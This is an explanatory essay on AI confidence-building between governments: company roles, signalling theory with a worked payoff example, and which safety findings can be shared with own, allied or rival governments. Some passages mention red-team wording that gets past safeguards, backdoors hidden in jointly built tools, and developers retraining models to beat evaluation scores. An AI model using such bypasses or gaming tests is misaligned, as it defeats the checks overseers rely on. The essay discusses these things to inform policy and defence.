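# Cooperation between AI companies and governments as a way to build trust between states

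## What confidence-building measures are, and why AI needs companies to take part

Confidence-building measures are steps that states take to reduce mistrust and avoid misreading each other's intentions. A government may announce a military exercise before its troops move, let foreign officers watch it, or keep a crisis hotline to a rival government. Diplomats developed these practices for armies and nuclear weapons during the Cold War. In recent years researchers, UN officials and some governments have proposed them for artificial intelligence (AI). Private companies, not governments, build the most capable AI systems, so a government that wants to reassure another about those systems needs the companies to take part.

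### Confidence-building, arms control and verification

The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, gives the standard definition of confidence-building measures, describing them as "planned procedures to prevent hostilities", to stop a conflict from escalating and to build trust between countries. This definition doesn't require a state to give anything up, whereas arms control limits what a state may own, build or deploy. Verification means using inspectors or instruments to check whether a state is keeping to such a limit or whether a declaration is true. For example, giving notice of a tank exercise is a confidence-building measure, a treaty that caps the number of tanks is arms control, and counting those tanks is verification. The UN General Assembly treated verification and confidence-building separately in 1988, when it commended a set of principles for verification and a separate set of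 guidelines for confidence-building.

In practice, confidence-building measures overlap with arms control. UNODA's *Military confidence building measures*, a catalogue of tried measures, has entries on verification missions and on restricting the number of weapons in use. Puscas notes in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that states have accepted such constraints more often in bilateral and regional deals than in worldwide ones. One regional example is the 1999 version of the Vienna Document, which limited how often a European state could hold exercises with more than 40,000 troops. For AI, it is more useful to define a confidence-building measure narrowly, as a step by which states or companies reduce mistrust and misreading of intentions without limiting weapons or capabilities, because governments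 that will not yet discuss limits may still agree to inform each other.

The term "confidence-building measures" entered diplomacy in 1975 with the *Helsinki Final Act*, agreed by 35 states at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe. The states agreed to notify one another of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, normally at least 21 days ahead, and to state the purpose, the area and the forces involved. They also agreed to invite observers, though the host decided how many could come and on what terms. These measures were all voluntary, and the Act covered disarmament separately. A US government paper of the time, now in the Ford Library, called the measures "modest but significant" and credited the smaller European countries with pressing for them.

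In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) count the voluntary nature of these measures as an advantage for AI. They argue that fewer parties have to bargain, a government that would not stake its credibility on a treaty may still join, and the terms can change as fast as the technology. But in UN talks on autonomous weapons, a number of states have worried that voluntary promises will displace binding ones. Pakistan argued there in 2023 that confidence-building measures complement legal rules and cannot replace them, while Türkiye wanted to start with the measures and proceed step by step. Puscas adds that dropping a voluntary measure can still have consequences, since other governments reacted sternly when states abruptly stopped long-standing self-reporting.

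### Why a government can promise little about AI alone

The governments at Helsinki controlled the military activities they disclosed. A defence ministry knows where its divisions are because it gives them their orders. With AI, the knowledge starts with the companies that develop the systems.

A developer is a company that trains AI models, and a frontier model is one of the most capable at the time. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or retrain it to be less safe. Nobody can tell what a model can do just by reading its weights, so the developer uses evaluations and red teaming to find out. Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. In red teaming, testers try to make the system fail or cause harm. The developer then adds safeguards, which are training and filters that stop the model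 from giving dangerous help.

AI companies hold the model weights and test results, and their engineers will usually be the first to learn of an accident. Shoker and colleagues observe that new capabilities are often discovered only in red teaming and safety tests after training has ended. Officials may struggle to give assurances to other states if they do not know which capabilities exist in their own country. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar weakness. Its members exchange declarations about their laboratories and research, but a state may report no major change while its biotech industry makes significant advances, according to Puscas, and agencies that fail to coordinate may file declarations with plain errors.

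Companies can publish safety research without necessarily losing their lead, because they can keep their methods for improving performance private. Shoker and colleagues distinguish a model's performance from its safety. The ability to explain nuclear physics is a capability, while a refusal to give details of bomb-building is a safety measure, and different research produces each. The separation has limits, since a test of how well a safeguard works may also reveal what it is meant to withhold.

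### Four relationships

Trust between states over AI depends on four relationships, and the parties to each want different assurances.

A company's own government wants to know what a frontier model can do, whether the safeguards work and whether a thief could copy the weights. The government cannot credibly vouch for the model to other states without examining it first. In return, the company wants assurance that officials will protect its trade secrets, including from competitors.

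An allied government, meaning one with security ties to the developer's home state, has much the same worries as the home government but less legal power over the company. Its citizens and agencies may use the model, so it needs some evidence that the tests were serious. The home government will want assurance that sensitive results go no further than the ally, so the company has to satisfy both.

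A rival government is one that treats the developer's home state as a strategic adversary. Each of the two governments wants to know that the other is not preparing to use AI against it, and each needs a way to tell an accident from an attack. Shoker and colleagues illustrate the second need with a case from 1988, when the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. The ship carried the most sophisticated anti-aircraft system of its day, which at first took the airliner for a military aircraft. The commander of a nearby US ship judged correctly that the plane was civilian, but he trusted the machine over his own judgment and said nothing. A foreign government watching such an event cannot easily tell whether a person or a machine made the mistake. If a frontier model were involved, even the home government might need the developer to explain what happened.

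The remaining relationship is between a company and a rival government, and each distrusts the other. The rival government wants to know whether the company serves its home state's military and whether its models are as safe as it claims. The company fears that these questions are a cover for copying its technology. The company's home government, though not directly involved, wants to be sure that the company is not giving away a national advantage.

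### The 2023 workshop and its six measures

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on these problems and published the proceedings in August 2023. People from AI companies, government, universities and civil society took part. Of the 23 named authors, ten worked for companies: five at OpenAI, two at the developer Anthropic, two at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and one at Microsoft. The others came from Berkeley and policy research institutes. No named author listed a government or a Chinese organisation as an employer, though some participants stayed anonymous. Shoker and colleagues also state that the claims do not represent the authors' organisations. The proceedings are therefore better evidence of what company staff and scholars thought feasible than of what a rival government would accept.

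The participants identified six measures:

- crisis hotlines
- incident sharing
- model and system cards
- content provenance and watermarks
- collaborative red teaming and table-top exercises
- dataset and evaluation sharing

Shoker and colleagues write in general terms that either AI companies or governments can carry out confidence-building measures. How much a company can do alone varies a good deal from measure to measure.

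An AI company can publish a system card, a document that sets out a model's intended uses, its limitations and the results of red teaming, without anyone's help. Readers don't get access to the model through the card, so it does little to help competitors rebuild the model, but outsiders also have trouble checking the card's claims. Cards often described the base model, before the final rounds of training, while the public could use only the finished version. Adversaries may also have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do.

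A company can also mark its output on its own. Provenance methods attach a cryptographic record of the origin and edits of a picture or text, while watermarks hide a statistical pattern in the output. Either could help a government in a crisis recognise a fabrication such as the March 2022 video in which Ukraine's President Zelenskyy appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. But rewording could strip watermarks from text, and ordinary JPEG compression could strip some from images. One company's watermark also does not help identify fakes from developers that use none.

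Companies can do part of the work of sharing datasets and evaluations. The workshop proposed collections of dangerous requests that a model should refuse, which would let developers test their models' refusals against a common standard. Small firms that cannot hire a large panel of experts would benefit most. On the most sensitive subjects, US arms-export rules are an obstacle because they restrict what anyone may tell foreigners about certain technologies with both civilian and military uses. Many companies avoided the problem by red teaming only with information those rules do not cover.

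Incident sharing also starts with the company, but a system for it needs disclosures from more than one firm. The participants could not settle what counts as an incident. Examples might include discovering that a model can design a biochemical agent, or a large-scale disinformation campaign that uses a model. They also left open why a firm would report its own failures, and how to ensure accurate reports while respecting intellectual property and users' privacy. They thought an informal meeting between companies might be enough to begin with. For something larger, they pointed to the computer emergency response teams that already handle cyber incidents.

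Collaborative red teaming and table-top exercises, in which officials and experts act out their responses to an imagined crisis, both require a partner. Shoker and colleagues recommend joint red teaming as a support for system cards, since a partner who has attacked the model does not have to rely on the card alone. NATO's cyber defence centre has shown that large joint exercises are possible. More than 2,000 experts from 32 countries attended its Locked Shields exercise in 2022. But even a simulation can be hard to arrange where trust is low.

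Only the hotline is run entirely by governments. A company can supply facts to the official who answers, but it cannot commit a state to anything. Governments may also refuse to answer. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the US defence secretary.

No one at the workshop was sure who should run these measures. Some suggested new offices in existing government agencies, while others wanted an international body that would reward states for accepting monitoring, for instance with access to shared data. Shoker and colleagues concede that data might be a weak incentive for the United States and China, which already have plenty.

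### The view from the United Nations

UNIDIR, an autonomous research institute within the UN, sought states' views on the subject. At the end of May 2024, it held a closed meeting with delegates from all of the UN's regional groups and asked them to score ten suggested measures, several of them in two versions. The delegates rated each from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and again for expected impact. Puscas reports the averages, some of which appear below.

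| Suggested measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish best practices for AI testing and evaluation | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Promote unofficial (track-two) exchanges between experts | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for high-risk uses of AI | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Start a new international mechanism on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
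| Create a UN expert group on confidence-building for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The most acceptable measure was one that a state can take by itself with few political drawbacks. Agreed principles for high-risk uses, which would involve a political commitment, scored highest for expected impact but lower for acceptability. Puscas cautions that the scores reflect the views of the delegates present and that a larger group might have voted differently. She also thinks new institutions scored poorly partly because small delegations already struggle to cover the existing forums.

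The UNIDIR list differs most clearly from the 2023 proceedings in that it almost leaves out companies. Its measures are for states to carry out, and industry comes up mainly in a participant's remark that a technology with civilian and military uses calls for engaging industry as well. Yet several of the measures would depend on companies. For example, a government can hardly publish best practices for testing frontier models without learning from the developers that test them. Puscas also describes how, when talks between states on outer space stalled, commercial operators began to define best practices on their own to protect their investments.

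The two lists also differ on constraint measures. Puscas includes them, for example as agreements not to use AI in particular contexts. Shoker and colleagues drew their categories from the UN's catalogue but left out its constraint measures, and they note that states rarely limit their own capabilities without a guarantee that their adversaries will do the same.

Sources also disagree about how many parties should be involved at the start. The 2023 proceedings favour small groups because bargaining is easier with fewer parties. At the UNIDIR workshop, some delegates argued that small groups produce local standards that would later be "impossible" to spread, although others noted that regional measures had worked well for cyber security. The case for starting small looks stronger for frontier models, because relatively few companies hold the information that other governments want. But a small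 group made up only of allies would do little to reassure rival states.

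## Deciding what a measure must show to change a rival's mind

Every government claims its intentions are peaceful, so a rival learns little from the claim. To change the rival's mind, a confidence-building measure has to provide evidence that a hostile government probably would not have provided. Political scientists developed this reasoning in research on arms races, and a few have recently applied it to AI.

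### The security dilemma

Steps a state takes to protect itself often make other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates this with the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size could also raid foreign coasts and cut countries off from their trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy, the British saw it as a threat directed at them and often overlooked that Germany had reason to fear their fleet too.

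The problem gets worse when leaders do not see it. A government that considers its own arms plainly defensive will take a rival's objection as a sign of guilt. Jervis quotes US Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who told senators in 1949 that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the Biblical line that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them.

Something similar can happen with AI. Anthropic has set out what it thinks America must do to stay ahead, and it praises the US export controls that limit China's supply of advanced chips. The company presents a lead as protection against threats, but officials in Beijing could easily read the same policy as an attempt to hold their country down. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers an extreme version of this fear. Some writers expect that the first country with AI better than humans at nearly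 all mental work would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could get its way on everything indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that such an advantage is possible, but a government that believed a rival was about to gain one might still go to war to prevent it.

### Why assurances prove little

A government that only wants to be safe will say so, but one that plans to attack later will say the same thing, because it benefits if its rival relaxes. Political scientists call such statements cheap talk, meaning that a government gives up nothing by making them, so its rival has little reason to believe them.

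Jervis points out that even leaders who make a sincere promise cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, because minds change and new opportunities arise. Patell and Guest think this worry is especially serious for AI, because no official has ever held the kind of power that the most advanced systems might give them. A rival may accept that today's leaders mean well and still doubt that they would behave the same way with that much power.

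Researchers disagree about how much rival states can achieve by talking. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) built a mathematical model of two states that are unsure whether military technology favours the attacker. Each state receives slightly imperfect information about this. Under their assumptions, both states always end up competing, even when each is certain that the other is trustworthy, because each still has some doubt about what the other thinks it believes. Letting one state send messages first did not change the outcome, and under some conditions neither did letting both. But Acharya and Ramsay acknowledge that in earlier models with different assumptions, talking first made cooperation more likely.

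Patell and Guest see some value in diplomacy. Officials who emphasise the same goals over a long period give a rival weak evidence, and regular talks give governments a place to negotiate commitments that would be more damaging to break.

### A worked example

Suppose two governments, A and B, must each decide whether to cooperate on AI or to race. In this invented example, A's payoff is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if A exploits B by racing while B cooperates, 2 if both race, and 0 if B exploits A in the same way.

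Government A is trustworthy in the sense used here because it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting government B. Jervis compares this situation to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which the hunters will all eat well if they stay at their posts, but any of them may chase a rabbit if he doubts the others. An untrustworthy government would rather exploit its rival than cooperate. It has the preferences of a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it will race whatever it expects the other side to do.

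Let p be the chance that B will reciprocate if A cooperates. A's expected payoffs are:

- from cooperating: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p
- from racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Cooperating is better when 4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3. If A starts with p = 0.4, it expects 1.6 from cooperating and 2.4 from racing, so it will race even though it would prefer that both sides cooperate. If B is also trustworthy and has the same doubts, B will race too.

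Now suppose someone proposes an inspection of B's AI work, which trustworthy governments would accept 90% of the time and untrustworthy ones 20% of the time. Out of 100 governments that look like B, A thinks 40 are trustworthy and 60 are not, so 36 trustworthy governments and 12 untrustworthy ones would accept. If B accepts, the chance that it is trustworthy rises to 36 out of 48, or 0.75, and A should cooperate.

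Suppose instead that the inspection is so mild that untrustworthy governments would accept it 80% of the time. Then 48 of them would accept, along with the 36 trustworthy ones. A measure that almost any government would accept shows very little, so B's acceptance raises A's belief that B is trustworthy only to 36 out of 84, or about 0.43, and A should still race.

If A starts with a belief of 0.4, trustworthy governments must be more than three times as likely as untrustworthy ones to accept before acceptance can change A's decision. Designers can miss that ratio by making an inspection too harsh as well as too mild. If trustworthy governments accepted only half the time, perhaps because they feared for their companies' trade secrets, and untrustworthy ones still accepted 20% of the time, acceptance would raise A's belief to 0.625, just short of the threshold. A refusal would also become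 a less reliable sign of hostility. In the first version of the example, a refusal would have lowered A's belief to about 0.08, so A would have badly misjudged an honest government that was only protecting its companies.

The 2/3 threshold depends on how much exploitation would hurt A. Jervis argues that states which can survive being cheated find it easier to trust. If exploitation left A with 1 instead of 0, A would need a belief of only 1/2 to cooperate. If it left A with −2, A would need 4/5. So a government that expects a rival's lead in AI to be decisive will demand much stronger evidence than one that expects to catch up. Patell and Guest see some hope here, because rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one against them. A measure might then only need to keep their fears below the point at which they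 would risk a war.

Even a trustworthy B has to trust A before it will cooperate, a condition that is missing from the example. Usually, then, both sides must offer evidence.

### What makes a signal costly

A costly signal is an act that reveals good intentions because a party with bad intentions would rarely find it worthwhile. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed mathematically that such signals can work if trustworthy states will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Both kinds of state lose if a rival takes advantage of their cooperation, but only the untrustworthy state also gives up the chance to exploit its rival. An act with the same drawbacks and benefits for both kinds of state therefore does not help a rival tell them apart, however large the drawbacks.

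*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies four kinds of costly signal to AI.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a commitment | Promising publicly to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Building large testing facilities |
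| Installment costs | Over time, whatever it does later | Keeping account of the AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it can recover some of the cost through its later conduct | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

Patell and Guest examine the same four kinds for a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage, and they are pessimistic about most of them. Both a restrained state and an aggressive one would want to avoid a preventive war, and the aggressive one would gain more by avoiding it. It would willingly accept sunk and installment costs, wait, and attack once it was strong enough. Breaking a public promise might do it little harm if nobody could punish it afterwards. They see more promise in reducible costs. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that would seize or destroy them if Washington broke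 its word. They add that Washington seems very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

Some signals also endanger the sender. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal their motives without endangering their security only when offensive and defensive weapons differ and neither has the advantage. AI does not fit the first condition well because, as Patell and Guest note, even a model without obviously threatening abilities could contribute to research that leads to new weapons.

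The other side may also discount a signal that deserves belief. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim, 2022) reports a survey experiment in which the US public showed a negativity bias, taking other states' aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but doubting more reassuring ones. Officials may judge differently from the public, but they have to defend their decisions to it.

### When a company's openness is evidence about its government

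In the worked example, B is a single actor. With AI, a company usually makes the disclosure, while the rival wants to know a government's intentions. CSET warns that a company's motives may diverge from those of its home state. A developer might publish its test results to attract customers, and its government might have no view on them. A rival would then learn something about the company but almost nothing about the state.

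A company's openness is evidence about its government when the government could have prevented it and a hostile government probably would have. Publishing a system card is not such evidence if hostile and peaceful governments would both allow it. A rival could infer more if a government let outsiders test a model that its own armed forces also used, because a government planning to use that model in an attack would have a strong reason to forbid the test.

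But a state can overrule a company. On 30 June 2026 the US Commerce Department lifted restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the decision as a major change after repeated reversals. In remarks carried in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had objected to how the government used its export-control powers, calling its interventions arbitrary and unexplained. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that an American company's promise about access to its models holds only while Washington permits it.

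A state can also buy what a company builds. Patell and Guest point to US defence awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, as evidence that the military wants these companies' technology. A rival cannot infer from a company's restraint how the military will use a model once it has one. Rivals may also assume that a company has close ties to its government when it has few. Patell and Guest cite Xiao's research on Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that surpassed human players at the board game Go. Xiao found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

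When a government has more control over its companies, a rival can rely less on a company's own promises but can infer more from a disclosure that the government chose to permit.

A secret programme would undermine even that inference. According to Patell and Guest, a rival that wanted firm guarantees would have to believe both that the AI systems it knows about are safe from its point of view and that no other highly capable systems exist. Ruling out hidden systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. A government that could keep its dangerous work elsewhere would lose little by opening a company's laboratory to visitors. In the worked example, untrustworthy governments might then accept the same inspection 80% of the time instead of 20%, and acceptance would raise A's belief to 0.43 instead of 0.75.

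Companies can add most to a government's credibility when they act on its word at their own expense. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* theorizes that when a leader announces international cooperation, firms may spend heavily to prepare for it. A leader who secretly planned to cheat would be unwilling to mislead them into wasting that money, so the announcement becomes more believable. The theory is about markets in general, but applied to AI, it would mean that a government's promise of joint testing gained credibility if developers spent large sums preparing for it. However, the strongest result requires intense competition, which may not exist among a handful of developers with contracts from the same government. CSET makes the more modest claim that compatible messages from government and company leaders can make commitments on AI more credible.

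### Whether small exchanges add up

Governments might not need a single costly signal if many small exchanges could build trust over time. Jervis gives good reasons to try this. When states break one large transaction into smaller ones, each can check whether the other has cooperated, and neither loses much if the other cheats. A state also gains little by cheating once compared with what it gains by continuing to cooperate.

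Small exchanges can in principle add up in the worked example too. Suppose trustworthy governments accept each small measure 90% of the time and untrustworthy ones 80% of the time. If each acceptance were independent evidence, ten in a row would raise A's belief from 0.4 to about 0.68, just over the threshold. But the acceptances are unlikely to be independent. A government waiting for a better moment to cheat has the same reason to accept the tenth measure as the first, so A learns much less from the later acceptances.

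Kydd recommends starting with a small exchange, but one that matters enough that a hostile state would rather cheat immediately than wait. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this idea in a laboratory at Purdue University with 321 people, almost all undergraduates. They paired the players for two-round games and gave each one either "benign" payoffs, which favoured mutual cooperation, or "hostile" payoffs, which favoured exploitation. Players knew only the odds that their partner was benign, which were one in three, one in two or two in three. The first-round stakes ranged from a fifth of the second-round stakes to double them.

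When the first-round stakes were lowest, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so a cooperative move was poor evidence of good intentions. At the highest stakes, benign players made nearly 85% of the cooperative moves, but many were too afraid to cooperate. Benign pairs were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate. This supports Kydd's reasoning, but Yoder and Haynes found much less cooperation than his model predicts. When the chance of having a benign partner was only one in three, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time even at intermediate stakes.

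Yoder and Haynes studied students playing for small sums, not governments, but they deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation. The players knew the exact odds and saw each other's moves perfectly. Real governments have neither advantage. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of repeated encounters, in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2023), shows that states can gradually learn about each other but can also fall into spirals of conflict.

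Small exchanges can sustain cooperation between states that do not trust each other, as long as each expects to need the other again. The incentive to cooperate would weaken if one side expected AI to make it so powerful that it no longer needed anyone's goodwill. Small exchanges seem more useful for getting governments used to working together, and for limiting losses while they try something larger, than for proving intentions.

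### False confidence

A measure that wrongly persuades a government to trust a rival can leave it worse off than no measure at all. Jervis, who did more than most to explain needless conflict, also describes the opposite mistake of trusting a hostile state. In the 1930s British leaders, partly because of their views on how the First World War had started, were inclined to believe that Hitler had only limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted security, but it helped bring disaster to Europe. The Cold War is another warning against assuming that distrust is a misunderstanding. *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (Kydd 2005) argues that most of the mistrust in the Cold War was justified because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy.

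The worked example shows how such a mistake can lower A's payoff. Suppose A believes that untrustworthy governments accept the inspection only 20% of the time, when the true rate is 80%. After B accepts, A puts the chance that B will cooperate at 0.75, so A cooperates. The true chance is 0.43, which gives A an expected payoff of about 1.7, compared with about 2.4 if it had ignored the inspection and raced. Even if A's estimates were right, one in four governments that accepted the inspection would be untrustworthy.

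Before deciding how much to relax if a rival accepts a measure, a government should therefore ask whether a hostile rival would accept it too. Some measures that hostile governments would readily accept are still worth having for other reasons. For example, a crisis hotline is poor evidence of good intentions, but it may help officials find out whether an incident was an accident, and they can use it without lowering their guard in other ways.

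## Choosing what can be shared, and with whom

A disclosure that reassures a rival can also help it, so a government or company has to ask what the other side could do with any AI safety material before offering to exchange it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to answer this question. Its 22 authors work at universities, think tanks and non-profit organisations, and none lists a Chinese institution, an AI company or a government as an employer, so officials in Washington or Beijing might rate the same topics differently.

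### Four risks and four areas of research

The framework starts from four things that could go wrong when rivals work together on safety:

- The work might advance the most capable AI systems in the world, including their harmful abilities.
- It might improve the rival's AI more than the leader's.
- It might expose secrets about something other than AI. For example, researchers who estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to a country's digital infrastructure need to know that infrastructure in detail.
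- It might give a hostile partner an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that the two sides build together.

Bucknall and colleagues then rate four areas of research against these risks. They use "protocols" to mean written procedures and best practices, and "infrastructure" to mean the computers and software that safety researchers share.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
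|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

No rating is worse than moderate, and Bucknall and colleagues say governments need not avoid the two riskier areas. They did not compare the areas' benefits, so a low rating means only that cooperation there would probably do little damage.

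### Why verification and protocols rate best

Verification exposes little because it only tests an existing claim. An inspector who checks a developer's claim that it trained a model on a particular dataset learns much less than one who sets out to discover what the training data was. The two sides can also agree beforehand which claims to check. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let states fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

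Inspectors in a data centre might still learn how its security systems work, and a partner might build a flaw into the tools that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find faults in them. A government is also more likely to trust a tool that its own engineers helped to build. But as of 2025, methods for proving that software meets its specification were inadequate for language models, and methods for checking how a country uses its AI chips had barely begun to develop.

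Protocols rate best because they mostly record what both sides already know. They might set out how to assess a model before release, or what a developer should do if a model crosses a danger threshold. They could draw on the safety frameworks that several Western developers have published and on the voluntary commitments that leading Chinese developers signed, which were released by CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry. The main danger is political, since states and firms have used international standard-setting to promote their own interests. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telecoms standards that Chinese actors pushed through an international body and then enforced on foreign companies in China, though they consider such misuse the exception.

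A hostile government could sign such protocols while giving up little, so signing them is weak evidence of a government's intentions. Verification could provide better evidence once the tools work.

### Why safety knowledge is often dual-use

Knowledge about making AI safe is often dual-use, meaning people can also use it to make AI more powerful or to do harm. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, gives several examples, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this technique, people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards answers that score well. Developers use it to make models behave acceptably, but a government could just as easily use it to instil its ideology. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the technique also improves models' performance.

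Sharing evaluations poses a similar problem. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers need to know which information a weapon-maker would lack, so anyone who reads a detailed test can learn which information is dangerous. A hostile developer can also use the score as a target and keep retraining a model until it scores higher. RAND adds that a test of hacking ability could help train a model to hack.

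Good testers also try to draw out a model's best performance, because a dangerous ability may not show up in a careless test. The techniques can be very simple. For example, telling a model to think step by step significantly improved its results on many tasks. A rival that learned a new technique like this in a safety exchange could apply it to its own models at once.

Security findings reveal weaknesses. If a red team discovers wording that gets past a safeguard, its report contains a working attack until the developer fixes the flaw.

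Even a method that only makes models more reliable makes them more useful, including to armed forces, which are more likely to adopt a system they can control. Basic research can have unexpected uses too. Researchers study the internal workings of models partly to show that a system is safe enough for its purpose, but RAND notes that in a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. Those designs are no safer, and they would most help developers who are short of advanced chips, as Chinese companies are under US export controls.

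Governments can sometimes separate the useful part of a topic from the dangerous part. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, built Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues think sharing this kind of software carries little risk, because it need not include the sensitive questions testers ask a model.

### Who should receive what

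What a company can share depends on the recipient as well as the topic. Bucknall and colleagues rate cooperation between rivals, but a company must also decide what to tell its own government and allied governments. The table below extends their reasoning to all three types of recipient.

| Candidate | Own government | Allied government | Rival government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definition of an incident | Share: officials need to know what companies should report | Share: the two countries can compare their records | Share: the definition needs no secret knowledge |
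| Evaluation methods | Share: officials must be able to repeat the tests | Share most: allies can build on each other's results | Share for subjects such as false or biased answers; withhold weapons tests and ways of drawing out hidden abilities |
| Results on dangerous capabilities | Share in full: officials cannot vouch for a model without them | Share under agreed secrecy: the ally's citizens may use the model | Share broad conclusions at most: details show which abilities are within reach |
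| Weight-security practices | Share: officials must judge whether a thief could copy the weights | Share standards and audit conclusions: the ally does not need the floor plan | Share general standards only: details would help a thief |
| Red-team findings | Share at once: officials may have to protect their own systems | Share early if the ally uses the model: it is exposed to the same flaw | Share after a fix, and sooner only if the rival faces the same danger: an unfixed flaw is a weapon |

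Even a shared definition, the easiest item to exchange, may be hard to agree on. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Each definition would commit governments to disclosing different things, and the first might require a company to report the theft of its most valuable asset.

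Bucknall and colleagues say that each developer's measures for securing model weights must stay confidential, but they think common technical standards are possible. Countries have already worked together on standards for cryptography while keeping their own systems secret. Engineers are working on ways for outsiders to check a company's security without seeing the weights.

Timing matters greatly when sharing red-team findings. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that sharing dual-use information requires different levels of access for different recipients, controlled channels or delayed release. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. The company withheld the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing to help selected organisations strengthen their defences. *How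 the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model.

The exclusion kept a powerful hacking tool away from a rival. It may also have left Chinese institutions less able to defend themselves against criminals who obtain a similar tool. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access might help China's cyber defences, but they consider the idea too politically toxic even to discuss in Washington.

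### The fear of helping a competitor catch up

Some critics of cooperation think any exchange with China will narrow the American lead. Recent events have strengthened their suspicions. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reports that the Trump administration accused Chinese companies of copying leading US models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and threatened sanctions. An official who believes Chinese companies are taking what they can will doubt that a safety exchange would stay within its limits.

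A common reply is that China's skilled researchers will make most of the same discoveries anyway. RAND sees some truth in this but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, particularly if AI progress at the leading companies becomes much faster. The reply is also weaker for unpublished techniques that improve a model's performance than for published safety methods. Withholding published methods would protect very little, because American and Chinese researchers already write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

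History gives some support to both sides. Bucknall and colleagues note that American joint ventures in China significantly boosted the country's technology industry. But in 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft had set up in 1998, introduced deep residual networks, a design that advanced AI everywhere, including at American companies.

### The danger of leaving a rival unsafe

Withholding safety methods is also risky, because an accident in one country can harm others. During the Cold War, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. American leaders had good reason to want Soviet weapons under firm control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar case for AI, comparing it to aviation, where Boeing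 and Airbus compete for sales but cooperate on safety. It cites Bucknall and colleagues for its examples of suitable topics, so its agreement with them is not independent support.

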